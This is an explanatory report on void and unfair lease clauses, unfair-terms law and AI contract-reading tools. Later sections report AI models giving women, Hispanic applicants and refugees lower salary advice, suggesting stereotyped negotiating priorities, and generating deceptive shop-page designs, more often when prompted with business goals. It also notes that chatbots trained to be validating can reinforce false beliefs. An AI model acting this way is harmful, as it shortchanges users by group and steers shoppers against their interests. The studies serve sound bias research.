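In a much larger study, Hoffman and Strezhnev collected about 170,000 residential leases that landlords had filed in Philadelphia eviction cases from 2005 to 2019. They converted the scans to text and searched for four kinds of clause. The table shows how they viewed each clause under Pennsylvania law and how often it appeared in leases without a housing subsidy.

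| Clause | Effect on the tenant, if valid | Legal status | Share of leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice waiver | The landlord can start eviction proceedings without the usual 15 to 30 days' notice | Probably lawful | 67% |
| Exculpatory clause | The landlord is not liable for negligence | Nearly always unenforceable | About 60% |
| "As-is" clause | The tenant gives up the warranty of habitability | Usually unenforceable | Between 12% and 60% |
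| Holdover penalty | A tenant who stays after the lease ends owes a multiple of the rent | Probably unenforceable in most of these leases | 12% |

Knowing how common each clause is would not help a tenant guess which ones are valid. The two most common clauses appear about equally often, yet one is probably lawful and the other is almost never enforceable. Valid clauses can also be harsh, such as the notice waiver, which Hoffman and Strezhnev call oppressive.

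These leases all ended up in court and come disproportionately from poorer areas, so they don't represent the whole city. Hoffman and Strezhnev argue that the bias is limited, because rents in the sample were close to the typical rent in each neighbourhood and landlords rarely vary their leases from tenant to tenant. The search was also more likely to miss a clause than to report one that wasn't there, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

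### How forms spread worse terms

In Philadelphia, all four clauses became more common as the rent rose from $500 to $1,500 a month, and they were more common in richer neighbourhoods. Furth-Matzkin had found fewer void terms in more expensive Boston leases, but in a far smaller sample. The Philadelphia pattern doesn't fit an explanation based only on bargaining power, under which the poorest tenants should have had the worst leases.

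Hoffman and Strezhnev trace it to shared forms, the ready-made leases that landlord associations and websites offer for a small fee. By their count, which is probably too low, the share of leases on these forms rose from about 34% in 2000 to over 43% in 2019. All four clauses were much more common in shared forms than in the leases landlords wrote themselves, which were often short and informal. Landlords also shifted toward forms that were worse for tenants. The National Apartment Association's lease didn't appear in the sample before 2010 but made up nearly 20% of it by 2019, while a more tenant-friendly form from the Greater Philadelphia realtors fell from about 6% to almost nothing.

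The holdover penalty is the clearest case. Hardly any leases from 2000 had one, but it spread rapidly after the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors included it in the 2013 edition of its form. It later appeared in some landlords' own leases.

Philadelphia comes close to the earlier invented example of a thousand landlords copying a template. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that nearly two-thirds of the city's landlords own only one or two units and may have no access to a lawyer. They download a form or use the first one they find on Google, and the article says they almost never mean to include bad terms. If so, counting the Philadelphia leases that contain a term mostly measures how often landlords downloaded forms that included it.

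The people who draft the forms can be more deliberate. Hoffman and Strezhnev recount a student's interview with a Philadelphia lawyer whose firm sold a popular lease. The lawyer had left out the realtors' form's description of tenants' remedies because landlords did not want their own lease to explain how to sue them. Landlords then treated the text "like the Bible" and refused to change it. Property managers also used it in new buildings without asking the firm, so one lawyer's choice on behalf of landlords spread through the market.

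Copying could also spread better terms if landlords use whatever form is easiest to find. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, the study led to the Philadelphia Fair Lease Project, which promotes a model lease containing only lawful terms.

### What a void clause does to a tenant

A clause that no court will enforce can still harm tenants, because most disputes never reach a judge and tenants often miss the hearing in those that do. Hoffman explained in Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) that a landlord can use a holdover penalty to scare a tenant into leaving without going to court. If the landlord sues and the tenant misses the hearing, the landlord wins by default, even when the term at issue is illegal.

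Furth-Matzkin's 2019 experiments tested how void lease clauses affect tenants' decisions. In the first, 397 people from Massachusetts imagined renting an apartment in Boston and signed one of three leases, which were identical except for one clause. One lease made the landlord liable for negligence, one didn't mention this liability, and one disclaimed it in a clause that is void under Massachusetts law. Participants then read that the roof had leaked two months after they complained about it, damaging a television that would cost $200 to repair. The law required the landlord to pay. A second experiment gave 105 people the same story, but asked them whether the landlord had to pay and offered a $2 bonus for the right answer. They could use any source, including the web.

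| Response | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease has the void clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage without contacting the landlord | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Thought the landlord had to pay (second experiment) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web (second experiment) | 66% | 91% | 57% |

The gap between 16% and 23% could be chance, so the first experiment doesn't show that a void clause makes people more likely to pay than no clause. In the second experiment, though, people who read the void clause were much less likely to know the law than people whose lease didn't address the issue, and less likely to look it up. Even among those who looked it up, only 52% concluded that the landlord had to pay, compared with 73% of those whose lease didn't address the issue.

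In the third experiment, with 405 tenants, Furth-Matzkin told half the participants that landlords must make repairs and cannot disclaim liability for failing to do so. Among people who had read the void clause, this information cut the share who would simply pay from 22% to 5% and raised the share who expected to win in court from 25% to 74%. Among those whose lease did not address the issue, it cut the share who would pay from 13% to 3%.

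The leaks were imaginary, and real tenants with money at stake might search harder, or might give in more easily for fear of souring relations with the landlord. Even so, the results suggest that a useful reply from an assistant would state the relevant law. Giving readers two plain facts about the law removed most of the harm, whereas nearly half of those who read the void clause still had the wrong answer after a search. An assistant that told such a tenant "that clause is standard" would probably do worse than no help, because it would confirm what the lease already implied.

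### How European and British law define an unfair term

Lawmakers can't list every unfair term in advance, so Article 3 of the EU's directive on consumer contracts sets a general test. According to the summary in *CLAUDETTE* (2018), a paper on software that detects unfair terms, a term is unfair if the parties did not individually negotiate it and, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. One example is a term that forces a consumer to go to arbitration in another country.

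The UK kept the test after leaving the EU, and its Consumer Rights Act extends the test to terms that the parties negotiated. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, published new guidance in July 2026. The guidance, *Unfair contract terms*, explains that a term fails only if it both creates a significant imbalance and is contrary to good faith.

The test for imbalance compares the rights and duties that the individual term gives each side. One warning sign is that the term leaves the consumer worse off than the ordinary law would. A term can fail the test because it could cause harm, even if the trader has never used it that way. According to the CMA, a term that lets a trader keep every advance payment no matter why the customer cancels could be unfair even if the service is good value.

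Good faith concerns how openly the trader presents the term and whether the trader uses it to take advantage of the consumer's weaker position. A central question is whether the trader could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The number of people who clicked "I agree" does little to answer this, because those negotiations never took place and, as the CMA accepts, most consumers don't read standard contracts thoroughly.

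A consumer is not bound by an unfair term, though the rest of the contract usually stands. A trader who uses an unfair term risks a penalty of up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater. The main exception is that courts generally can't review the price or the main subject of the contract for fairness if the trader states them clearly and prominently. A customer who knowingly pays too much for a gym membership therefore can't get a lower price by arguing that the price is unfair.

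### Where custom does count

Custom has the most legal force where a contract is silent. Sally and John never discussed most of what could go wrong with the bicycle, and Ben-Shahar points out that courts fill such gaps partly from local custom and usual market practice. Common practice can then become part of what the parties owe each other. This is reasonable because people who leave something unsaid often expect the usual arrangement, but it does not justify enforcing a written clause that contradicts the law.

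Custom also counts in the British test, but only if it is fair. The CMA says an obligation may be a sign of imbalance if it is out of line with "fair and equitable practices which prevail in the relevant field". A trader therefore can't defend a term merely by showing that competitors use it too.

A court may give little weight to a comparison with similar charges. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a parking charge challenged by a motorist who had overstayed a free two-hour limit, partly because the amount was not exorbitant compared with similar parking charges. Other operators' charges were some evidence that the amount was reasonable, but the court also considered whether it was higher than necessary to keep spaces free, how clear the signs were and how easily the driver could have avoided paying.

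American law gives custom a more prominent role. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a court refuse to enforce a term that was "unconscionable", or grossly unfair, when the parties made the contract. The court must first let both sides present evidence of the term's commercial setting, purpose and effect. In the best-known case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court in Washington endorsed a test that compares the terms with "the mores and business practices of the time and place".

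Courts have good reason to hear such evidence, because a judge who has never sold furniture on credit may find a term shocking when it solves a real problem in the trade, and other sellers' practice can reveal that problem. But the practice should not settle the matter, because a whole trade can be at fault, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case. *Unconscionability and Standardized Contracts*, an article on how courts have used section 2-302, describes standard forms as "unchecked commercial legislation" that serves whoever wrote it. If that is right, firms that defend a term by pointing to its commercial setting are partly citing rules they wrote themselves. Radin's proposal would go further and count widespread use against some clauses.

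Philadelphia's leases show why a term's purpose should count for more than its frequency. A landlord could not have defended a holdover penalty as usual in 2005 but could have by 2019, largely because a realtors' association had added the clause to its form. Yet a tenant who stayed an extra month would have cost the landlord about the same in both years.

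## AI systems that read and judge contracts

Tenants in Furth-Matzkin's study did much better once somebody told them the law, but most people who sign a lease have nobody to ask. Software that reads contracts for customers could give them this advice. How far they can rely on its assessment depends on whether it compares the terms with other contracts or with the law.

### Scoring a contract against its industry

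In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher proposed software to read and judge contracts, which they called a "smart reader". They argued in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* that language models could simplify a contract, tailor the explanation to the reader, interpret the terms and rank the contract against others.

*Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, a short 2022 article by the same two professors in The Regulatory Review, gives an example. Someone buying a tablet finds a licence clause headed "Controlling Law and Severability". The buyer learns from the model that California law applies unless the buyer lives in the UK and, after asking what "severability" means, that the rest of the licence still applies if a court finds part of it unenforceable. The buyer understands the clause but still doesn't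 know whether any part of the licence is unenforceable, because the licence doesn't include that information.

Better summaries wouldn't solve this. Arbel and Becher's *How Smart are Smart Readers?* later found that summaries cut contract length by 66.9% and saved nearly 15 minutes of reading, without losing much essential information. But a landlord who includes a void clause rarely says that it is void, so a faithful summary won't say so either. Arbel (2022) hosts a machine-written summary of the original article that lists "overcompliance" among the risks. If the software doesn't point out unenforceable terms, people may obey them.

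A smart reader would also score each contract and show the score beside the industry average, along with competitors that offer better terms. Jotwell's review of the article describes the industry score as an aid to comparison shopping, and it would work well for that. A tenant choosing between two apartments could see which lease is better than usual.

The average is much less helpful for judging a clause that many contracts share. Suppose a bad clause takes c points off a contract's score, and a share p of the industry's contracts contain it. The clause then lowers the industry average by p × c, so it sets a contract back, relative to that average, by only

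c − pc = c(1 − p)

Suppose the clause lowers a lease's score by 10 points. If 16% of leases contain it, as with the early late fee in Boston, a lease with the clause loses 8.4 points relative to the average. If 60% contain it, roughly the share of Philadelphia leases that excuse the landlord from negligence, the lease loses 4. If every lease contains it, the lease loses nothing, and no competitor offers anything better. The clause is equally bad for the tenant in all three cases.

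The lease's own score would still be 10 points lower if the scoring's designers counted the clause as a fault. But a consumer who sees a score of 55 beside an average of 56 will probably conclude that the lease is fine.

Arbel and Becher also warned that firms could word their contracts to mislead the software, and that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too soon once terms were easier to understand.

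### Predicting a hidden clause

For some legal questions, typical contracts are a good guide. When a court fills a gap in a contract, it usually says it is working out what the parties would have agreed to. Many scholars doubt that the rest of the contract offers much evidence of this, and worry that judges fill the gap with their own preferences.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how much evidence there is. Hoffman also co-wrote the Philadelphia lease study. They took real contracts, hid a clause, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked readers to predict the outcome. Arbel and Hoffman knew what the clause said, so they could mark every prediction right or wrong.

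The study began with three contracts from court files. The first was between a booking agency and a rapper who cancelled a show after a fall. Its hidden clause let the agency keep its commission unless the agency's own gross negligence had stopped the show. The second was between a law firm and an injured worker who, the day after hiring the firm, accepted $60,000 from the employer without consulting the lawyers. Its hidden clause said the worker still owed the full fee, a third of the settlement. The third was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company that forecast it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. Its hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast.

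Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Law students scored in between, and the differences among these three groups could be due to chance. Six language models, each run 20 times, were right 88% of the time, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models had a large lead on the rapper's contract, where lay readers did barely better than guessing. On the bottle contract, the models only matched the lay readers. Lawyers did worse than both, mostly because they expected the tea company to owe money only for signed purchase orders. That is probably the usual arrangement in the industry, but these parties had agreed to different terms.

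Each hidden clause had a follow-up question about one of its details, such as the price of the bottles. People answered both questions correctly about 26% of the time and models 54% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. But of the 84 model runs that had correctly said the tea company must pay, none got the price right. Nearly all chose the price in the contract's first section instead of the different price set by the hidden clause.

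### How much comes from the contract and how much from habit

To find out what the models relied on, Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. It didn't fall at all for the law firm and the bottles, so the models could evidently answer from general knowledge of such deals. It dropped almost to the level of guessing for the rapper's contract. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy was 60%, because the models changed their predictions less than they should have. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from each contract's wording.

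They then extended the test to 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The models were right 87% of the time. The two models with published training cut-off dates were just as accurate on contracts filed after those dates, so their accuracy can't have come from seeing the answers in training. The models did best on documents that follow a template, such as promissory notes (98%), and worse on employment agreements (76%) and on terms that parties tend to negotiate, such as who compensates whom for losses (61%).

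The models correctly predicted the hidden clause 93.6% of the time when it matched the market or legal default, but 59.8% of the time when it didn't. Together with the overall accuracy, these percentages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses departed from the default, and that those 22 accounted for nearly 60% of the errors.

A model that always gave the usual term would have got almost none of the departures right, so the models clearly used the text as well. But Arbel and Hoffman used a language model to decide which clauses were departures, and they call this result suggestive. If that model shared the others' expectations, it may have tended to call a clause unusual in the cases where the others went wrong, which would exaggerate the gap.

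All six models got the same five contracts wrong. In each, the hidden clause reversed a usual rule. One licence, for example, let the customer pass its rights to anybody without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models gave the same wrong answer, so someone who checks one assistant's reading of an unusual contract against another's may get the same mistake from both.

### What the critics say, and what a correct prediction proves

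*Generative Gap Filling* partly answers critics of an earlier paper in which Arbel and Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein objected that no experiment could show whether such a method was right, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgments depend heavily on how the prompt is worded and which model is used. Brandon Waldon and colleagues warned that users can easily steer a model towards the answer they favour.

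Arbel and Hoffman reply that the hidden clause is a ground truth. They recalculated Choi's results for GPT-4.1 and found that its verdict changed in at most 3% of 2,000 rewordings for two of his five questions, but in up to about half for two others. They point out that all five questions came from hard appeals, and that people disagree about such questions too. By their own figures, though, the models differed from the average human answer about as much as a typical person did, which shows only that the models are no worse than people. To limit steering by litigants, they want each side to disclose its prompts and let the other side run its own. They also suggest that contracts name a model in advance, so that nobody can pick a favorable one after a dispute begins.

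The reply to Grimmelmann and colleagues succeeds for the question the experiment tested, which is what the drafters wrote. It is less certain that the same accuracy extends to terms nobody wrote. Parties may have left a gap because they disagreed, or because the event was too strange to foresee. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their results show little about cases where the parties would have disagreed or where the question is what the rule *ought* to be.

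When the aim is to recover what the parties meant, it makes sense to rely on what is typical. About 97 of the 119 hidden clauses followed the default, so someone with no other information who guessed the default would be right about four times in five. Companies that negotiate with lawyers also know the usual terms and can write something different if they want to. How often a term appears is therefore direct evidence of what parties like these tend to agree to, which is the question here.

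Judging fairness is different, because the experiment counts a prediction as correct if it matches the contract, however bad the contract is. A model gets full marks for predicting that an injured worker owes about $20,000 for a settlement that the lawyers did nothing to obtain. If the number of days in the Massachusetts tenant's late-fee clause were hidden, a model would be marked correct for predicting the landlord's "five" and wrong for predicting "thirty", although the clause is void and the law requires thirty.

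Gap filling is also harder for consumer contracts. Arbel and Hoffman admit that it is odd to ask what the parties would have bargained for when nobody bargained, but they doubt that surveying consumers about their reasonable expectations would be better, because consumers form those expectations from the contracts firms already give them. This criticism of surveys is fair, but it also applies to a model, which learns from the same contracts. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a model's answers may favour firms, and argue that using a model is at least cheaper than a survey and easier to challenge in court.

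### Checking clauses against a legal standard

Other researchers have built systems to detect unfair or unenforceable clauses. In an early example, the CLAUDETTE project, researchers labelled the potentially unfair clauses in 50 online terms-of-service agreements and trained software to recognise them. These labels don't depend on how many companies use a clause, so a system trained on them has a standard other than frequency.

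Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, used a larger version of the CLAUDETTE data, with 9,414 clauses, 11% of them unfair. They trained BERT, a small language model, on labelled examples. They also gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4o a list of what makes a clause unfair and asked them to classify clauses, without training them on the data.

All the general-purpose models caught about 90% of the unfair clauses (their recall), but most of their warnings were false alarms. The share of warnings that were correct (precision) was 42.7% for o3-mini, the best of them, and 29.3% for GPT-4o. BERT had 89.2% on both measures.

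The comparison favors BERT because its test had a smaller share of fair clauses that it could wrongly flag as unfair. The published percentages imply that about half the clauses in that test were unfair, compared with 11% in the test of the general-purpose models. To make the systems comparable, the table applies their error rates to 1,000 clauses, of which 109 are unfair.

| System | Unfair clauses caught, out of 109 | Fair clauses wrongly flagged, out of 891 |
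|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled clauses | 97 | about 100 |
| o3-mini, with a prompt only | 99 | 134 |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt only | 97 | 236 |

On a realistic mix of fair and unfair clauses, about half of BERT's warnings would also be false alarms. When Juttu and colleagues ran it on 937 clauses from ordinary websites, it flagged 20% of them. These error rates would produce about that result if 11% of the clauses were unfair.

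In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) found the same tendency in a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave it the categories that experts had used to label clauses under the EU directive. It caught 94.7% of the unfair clauses but wrongly flagged 51.1% of the lawful ones about liability and the scope of the service. They then had a stronger model study the mistakes and write 11 short rules, many of them exceptions that Gemini had to check before looking for a violation. With these rules, accuracy rose from 75% to 86%, and false alarms on lawful termination clauses fell from 17.6% to none.

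Once the prompt told these models what counts as unfair, they mostly erred by being too strict. They did not accept clauses just because the clauses were familiar. A tenant who gets too many false warnings may start to ignore them all or turn down a good lease, but neither problem comes from mistaking what is common for what is acceptable.

### When a legal checker says "standard"

ContractNerd is a tool for ordinary readers. The user uploads a contract and chooses a state, and a language model compares each clause with that state's regulations. It also compares the whole document with a complete standard agreement to find missing terms. This is a sensible use of what is typical, since a tenant whose lease doesn't cover the return of the deposit, for example, has good reason to ask about it.

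Sinkala, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested ContractNerd on 102 rental clauses, and it classified 85.3% of them correctly. It missed about a quarter of the unenforceable clauses, and about a fifth of the clauses it called unenforceable were enforceable. Calling every clause enforceable would have been right 69% of the time, and two rival products, Legly and YesChat, scored below that. A third, goHeather, scored 74.6%, and the difference between its score and ContractNerd's could be due to chance.

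Sinkala and colleagues also published some of the tools' explanations, including their replies about a flat $50 late fee in New York. New York caps late fees at $50 or 5% of the monthly rent, whichever is less. goHeather's reply first described a fixed late fee as "standard", then gave the cap and a warning that the clause could break the law if the rent was under $1,000. ContractNerd classified the clause as enforceable in most contexts and gave the same cap, but the tenant would have to work out when $50 was too much. Clayton Gillette, a professor of contract law who reviewed the replies, considered both accurate. The word "standard" did little harm in goHeather's reply because the legal limit immediately followed it.

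ContractNerd came closer to treating what is common as acceptable when it assessed another clause, which made the tenant liable for early termination fees "as specified" without giving an amount. It rated the clause low risk, cited no regulation, and explained only that such liability is "a standard lease provision". goHeather rated the same clause high risk because the tenant couldn't tell how much the fee would be. Gillette didn't fault ContractNerd's rating, and noted that a reasonable fee may be hard to know in advance. The rating may be right, but ContractNerd's explanation would apply equally well to a common clause that was void. One example also can't show how often this happens.

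### What people ask chatbots about their disputes

Most people with a legal problem are more likely to turn to a general chatbot than to a specialised contract checker. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute, 26% had. Of the 233 chatbot users, 77 shared their actual conversations, which are better evidence than answers about how people might use a chatbot. However, the users presumably left out conversations they found embarrassing.

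Many asked directly about their rights, such as those over faulty goods, tenancy deposits or unfair dismissal. Others wanted help with a letter, or wanted an email from their own lawyer put into "normal person language". One asked whether a solicitor's actions were normal for solicitors. That question is ambiguous in the same way as the tenant's. If most solicitors work the same way, the client may have little reason to feel singled out but could still have grounds for a complaint.

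Some people also wanted reassurance. They described feeling frightened or powerless, and one asked the chatbot to agree that a medical negligence claim was sound. JUSTICE points to evidence that training chatbots to be warm and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. Someone who hopes a worrying clause is normal may be reassured to hear that it is standard and ask nothing further.

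The chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone, so other sources could have corrected some bad answers. But chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have sought a solicitor's advice (34% compared with 45%).

JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies. None of the other studies directly tests whether an assistant excuses an unfair term because it is "standard". Juttu and colleagues, Badhe and Tiwari, and Sinkala and colleagues asked their systems to judge unfairness or enforceability, while Arbel and Hoffman asked for a prediction. A tenant who asks "Is this normal?" has not specified whether they want a judgment or a prediction.

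### The five-day late fee, answered by frequency and by law

Suppose the Massachusetts tenant's rent is due on 1 September, and the tenant pays on 10 September, late enough for the lease's $50 fee.

An assistant that judged lease clauses by how common they are could tell a tenant that only 11 of the 70 Boston leases in Furth-Matzkin's sample charged a late fee before thirty days. That might help the tenant ask the landlord to change the clause, but the tenant still wouldn't know whether to pay the $50 late fee.

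An assistant that based its answer on the law would apply section 15B of chapter 186 of the Massachusetts General Laws, which bars late fees until rent is thirty days overdue. If rent is due on 1 September, the landlord can't charge a late fee before 1 October, so a tenant who pays on 10 September owes none.

A good reply could be short: "In Massachusetts, your landlord can't charge a late fee until the rent is thirty days late, even if the lease says five. If you pay before then, you don't owe the $50 fee. You could ask the landlord to correct the clause before you sign." The tenant can check the claim against the statute.

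The thirty-day rule alone doesn't settle whether the tenant owes the $50 if they still haven't paid by October. The landlord might argue that the fee is now due, and the tenant might answer that the landlord can't charge any fee under a clause that broke the rule from the start. An assistant should also look for court decisions on this question or tell the tenant that the answer is uncertain.

The legal answer also depends on where the apartment is. With a rent of $2,000, 5% is $100, so New York's cap would be $50 and this fee would be within it. A checker set to New York could therefore approve the amount and cite a real statute, but the tenant in Boston would still not know that the fee was charged too early. If the tenant hasn't mentioned the state, the assistant should ask.

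## Advice on pay, shop pages and relationships

A statute settles when a Boston landlord may charge a late fee, but no statute sets what salary a job applicant should ask for or when somebody should leave a partner, and the rules on a shop's web pages allow many designs. This makes it harder to notice when an assistant's advice on pay, shop pages or relationships merely repeats what is common. Researchers have studied all three kinds of advice, but they were looking for bias, deception or caution rather than prevalence inference, so their results could have other causes.

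### Salary advice for matched applicants

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked AI models what salary an applicant should request before a job interview. Every applicant wanted a junior or senior "Specialist" job in Denver, in one of five fields. The prompts for each job differed only in a phrase describing the applicant, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. Four of the study's five models gave salary advice (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus), and each answered every prompt 30 times.

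The researchers compared the applicants in pairs, for example men with women or migrants with refugees, and found a significant difference in 111 of 400 comparisons. Chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. On average, the models recommended the highest figures for men, Asian applicants and expatriates, and the lowest for women, Hispanic applicants and refugees. When the researchers combined these traits, the models recommended significantly more for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

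The paper charts the amounts instead of listing them, but it marks which differences are significant. The table counts those marks. The highest possible count is 8, because four models each advised on a junior and a senior job.

| Field | Men and women | Four ethnic groups | Expatriates, migrants and refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Business administration | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Law | 3 | 2 | 7 |
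| Social sciences | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Engineering | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Sex made a difference less often than ethnicity or migration status, though comparing three or four groups is also more likely to show a difference than comparing two. The words "expatriate" and "refugee" may also imply different bargaining positions, since an employer may have recruited the expatriate from abroad, while a refugee may need the first job available.

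### Where the $120,000 gap comes from

The best-known figures linked to this study seem to be a single illustration from outside its experiment. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 told a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same prompt to ask for $400,000. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* repeated the pair as an example of what the researchers found. But the paper did not test o3, and its chart scales go up to only about $150,000, even for medicine. The Next Web credits its screenshots of the two answers to Ivan Yamshchikov, one of the paper's authors.

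The Birchtree blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* gave o3 the same prompt once for a man and once for a woman, and the woman got the higher figure. One pair of answers proves little, so this doesn't show that o3 favours women.

The blogger then let o3 explain its answer instead of giving only a number. It wrote that female physicians earn about 15–20% less than male ones, and advised the woman to open negotiations at 5–10% above the local 75th percentile to help offset the gap.

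### Predicting an offer and choosing what to ask for

People can check whether a pay forecast is right. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, and that GPT-5.4's estimates closely match national benchmarks for each occupation. Knowing what is common helps here because what others earn for the same work is good evidence of what an employer will pay. Many workers lack that evidence. OpenAI cites research in which people whose pay would have risen or fallen by about 10% if they changed jobs expected a change of only about 1%.

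Advice on what to ask for also depends on how hard to push. If an applicant requests an amount a, the employer accepts with probability p(a), and the applicant otherwise falls back on the employer's opening offer o, then

expected pay = p(a) × a + (1 − p(a)) × o

A forecast supplies the opening offer, o, and the probabilities, and the adviser chooses the request, a. In an invented example, an employer opens at $100,000 for men and $95,000 for women. Its upper limit is the same for both and is equally likely to be anywhere from $100,000 to $120,000. The best request is then halfway between the opening offer and $120,000, which is $110,000 for a man and $107,500 for a woman. The woman's best request is lower because a refusal would leave her with a lower offer, but the gap in requests is only half the gap in offers. If she also asked for $110,000, she would lose only about $300 on average.

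In another case, the employer cuts women's requests by 10% and men's by 5%. To end up with $100,000, a woman should then ask for about $111,000 and a man for about $105,000. The employer treats women worse in both cases, but the best advice for a woman is to ask for less in the earlier case and more in this one. A model that lowers a woman's request just because women earn less hasn't worked out which case applies.

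In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction, noting that such advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. They asked four versions of ChatGPT what a graduate's opening offer should be in talks with Google, and sent each version 98,800 prompts. The graduate's pronouns significantly affected the answer in all four, but less than whether the prompt asked on behalf of the graduate or the employer. The answers evidently depended in part on whose interests the models were serving, which is necessary for advice but not for a forecast.

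### The gap in newer models

The gap between men and women persists in later models. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only names and pronouns revealed the candidate's sex. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men than for women, and the difference ranged from $1,594 (Llama) to $15,915 (Claude). They also gave men a wider negotiating range.

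The models also suggested different priorities for women and men. When they ranked 25 terms a candidate could negotiate, they placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men. In an earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended questions, 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, although no prompt mentioned children. Users may find this difference harder to notice than a low salary figure, because asking for parental leave is reasonable advice and a woman who receives it can't see that a man with the same career was advised to ask for stock options instead.

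### Pay statistics or stereotypes

One possible explanation is that the models have learned that women earn less and repeat this as advice. The sizes of the gaps neither confirm this nor rule it out. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models acting as hiring managers paid women less than men, but by notably less than the actual US pay gap. A model that copied real pay exactly might also show a smaller gap, because the test compares men and women in the same job, and part of the national gap comes from men and women doing different jobs.

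Stereotypes are another explanation, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for it. Five older models were given résumés with identical work history, education and skills, and asked to estimate a salary as a recruiter would. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. But the descriptions also differed, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Another test, with four models and two kinds of recruiter, varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations, whereas the male names, titles and pronouns did so in four. Statistics on men's and women's pay don't directly explain why a "decisive" candidate would get a higher estimate than an "empathetic" one of the same sex.

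Born and colleagues also found signs of stereotyping. They asked 500 American adults which of the 25 terms they associated with a traditional breadwinner and which with a caregiver. These ratings correlated strongly with the differences between the models' priorities for men and women (0.71, ignoring the sign).

The models might instead be predicting what women want, since women may on average value flexible work more. Born and colleagues reply that it is still discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has said nothing about their own wishes, even if the average is accurate. The prediction also explains the ranking of parental leave better than the lower salary targets. A woman may be willing to give up some pay for flexible hours, but that is a poor reason to start by asking for a lower salary before anyone has offered her those hours.

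Researchers could keep stereotypes out of the test by inventing a group. They could tell a model that employees whose surnames begin with A to M earn 0%, 10% or 20% less than colleagues in the same job, and that the employer has the same upper pay limit for everyone. In separate conversations, they would ask what salary an applicant from this group will be offered, what the applicant should request and what would be fair. The predicted offer should fall as the stated gap grows, and the recommended request might reasonably fall a little. If the salary the model gave as fair also fell, that would be a prevalence inference.

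### Deceptive designs in generated shop pages

A shopkeeper with no design experience who asks an assistant to build a web page gets advice in the form of finished code. For *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, from search boxes to forms for cancelling a membership. Annotators with a background in interaction design then looked for deceptive designs, which steer people into choices that benefit the company but go against their own interests. Examples include a sign-up window with no close button and a cancellation page that only lets customers pause their membership. The researchers counted a design as deceptive only if at least two annotators agreed.

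They found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components. A third of the prompts didn't specify whose interests mattered. Another third listed business goals, such as maximising sales and time on the site, and the rest listed usability principles, such as giving clear feedback.

| Prompt | Components with a deceptive design | Deceptive designs found |
|---|---|---|
| No stated interest | 52.5% | 294 |
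| Business goals | 68.3% | 504 |
| Usability for shoppers | 46.7% | 263 |

The business goals significantly raised the share of components with a deceptive design, but the reduction from the usability principles could be due to chance.

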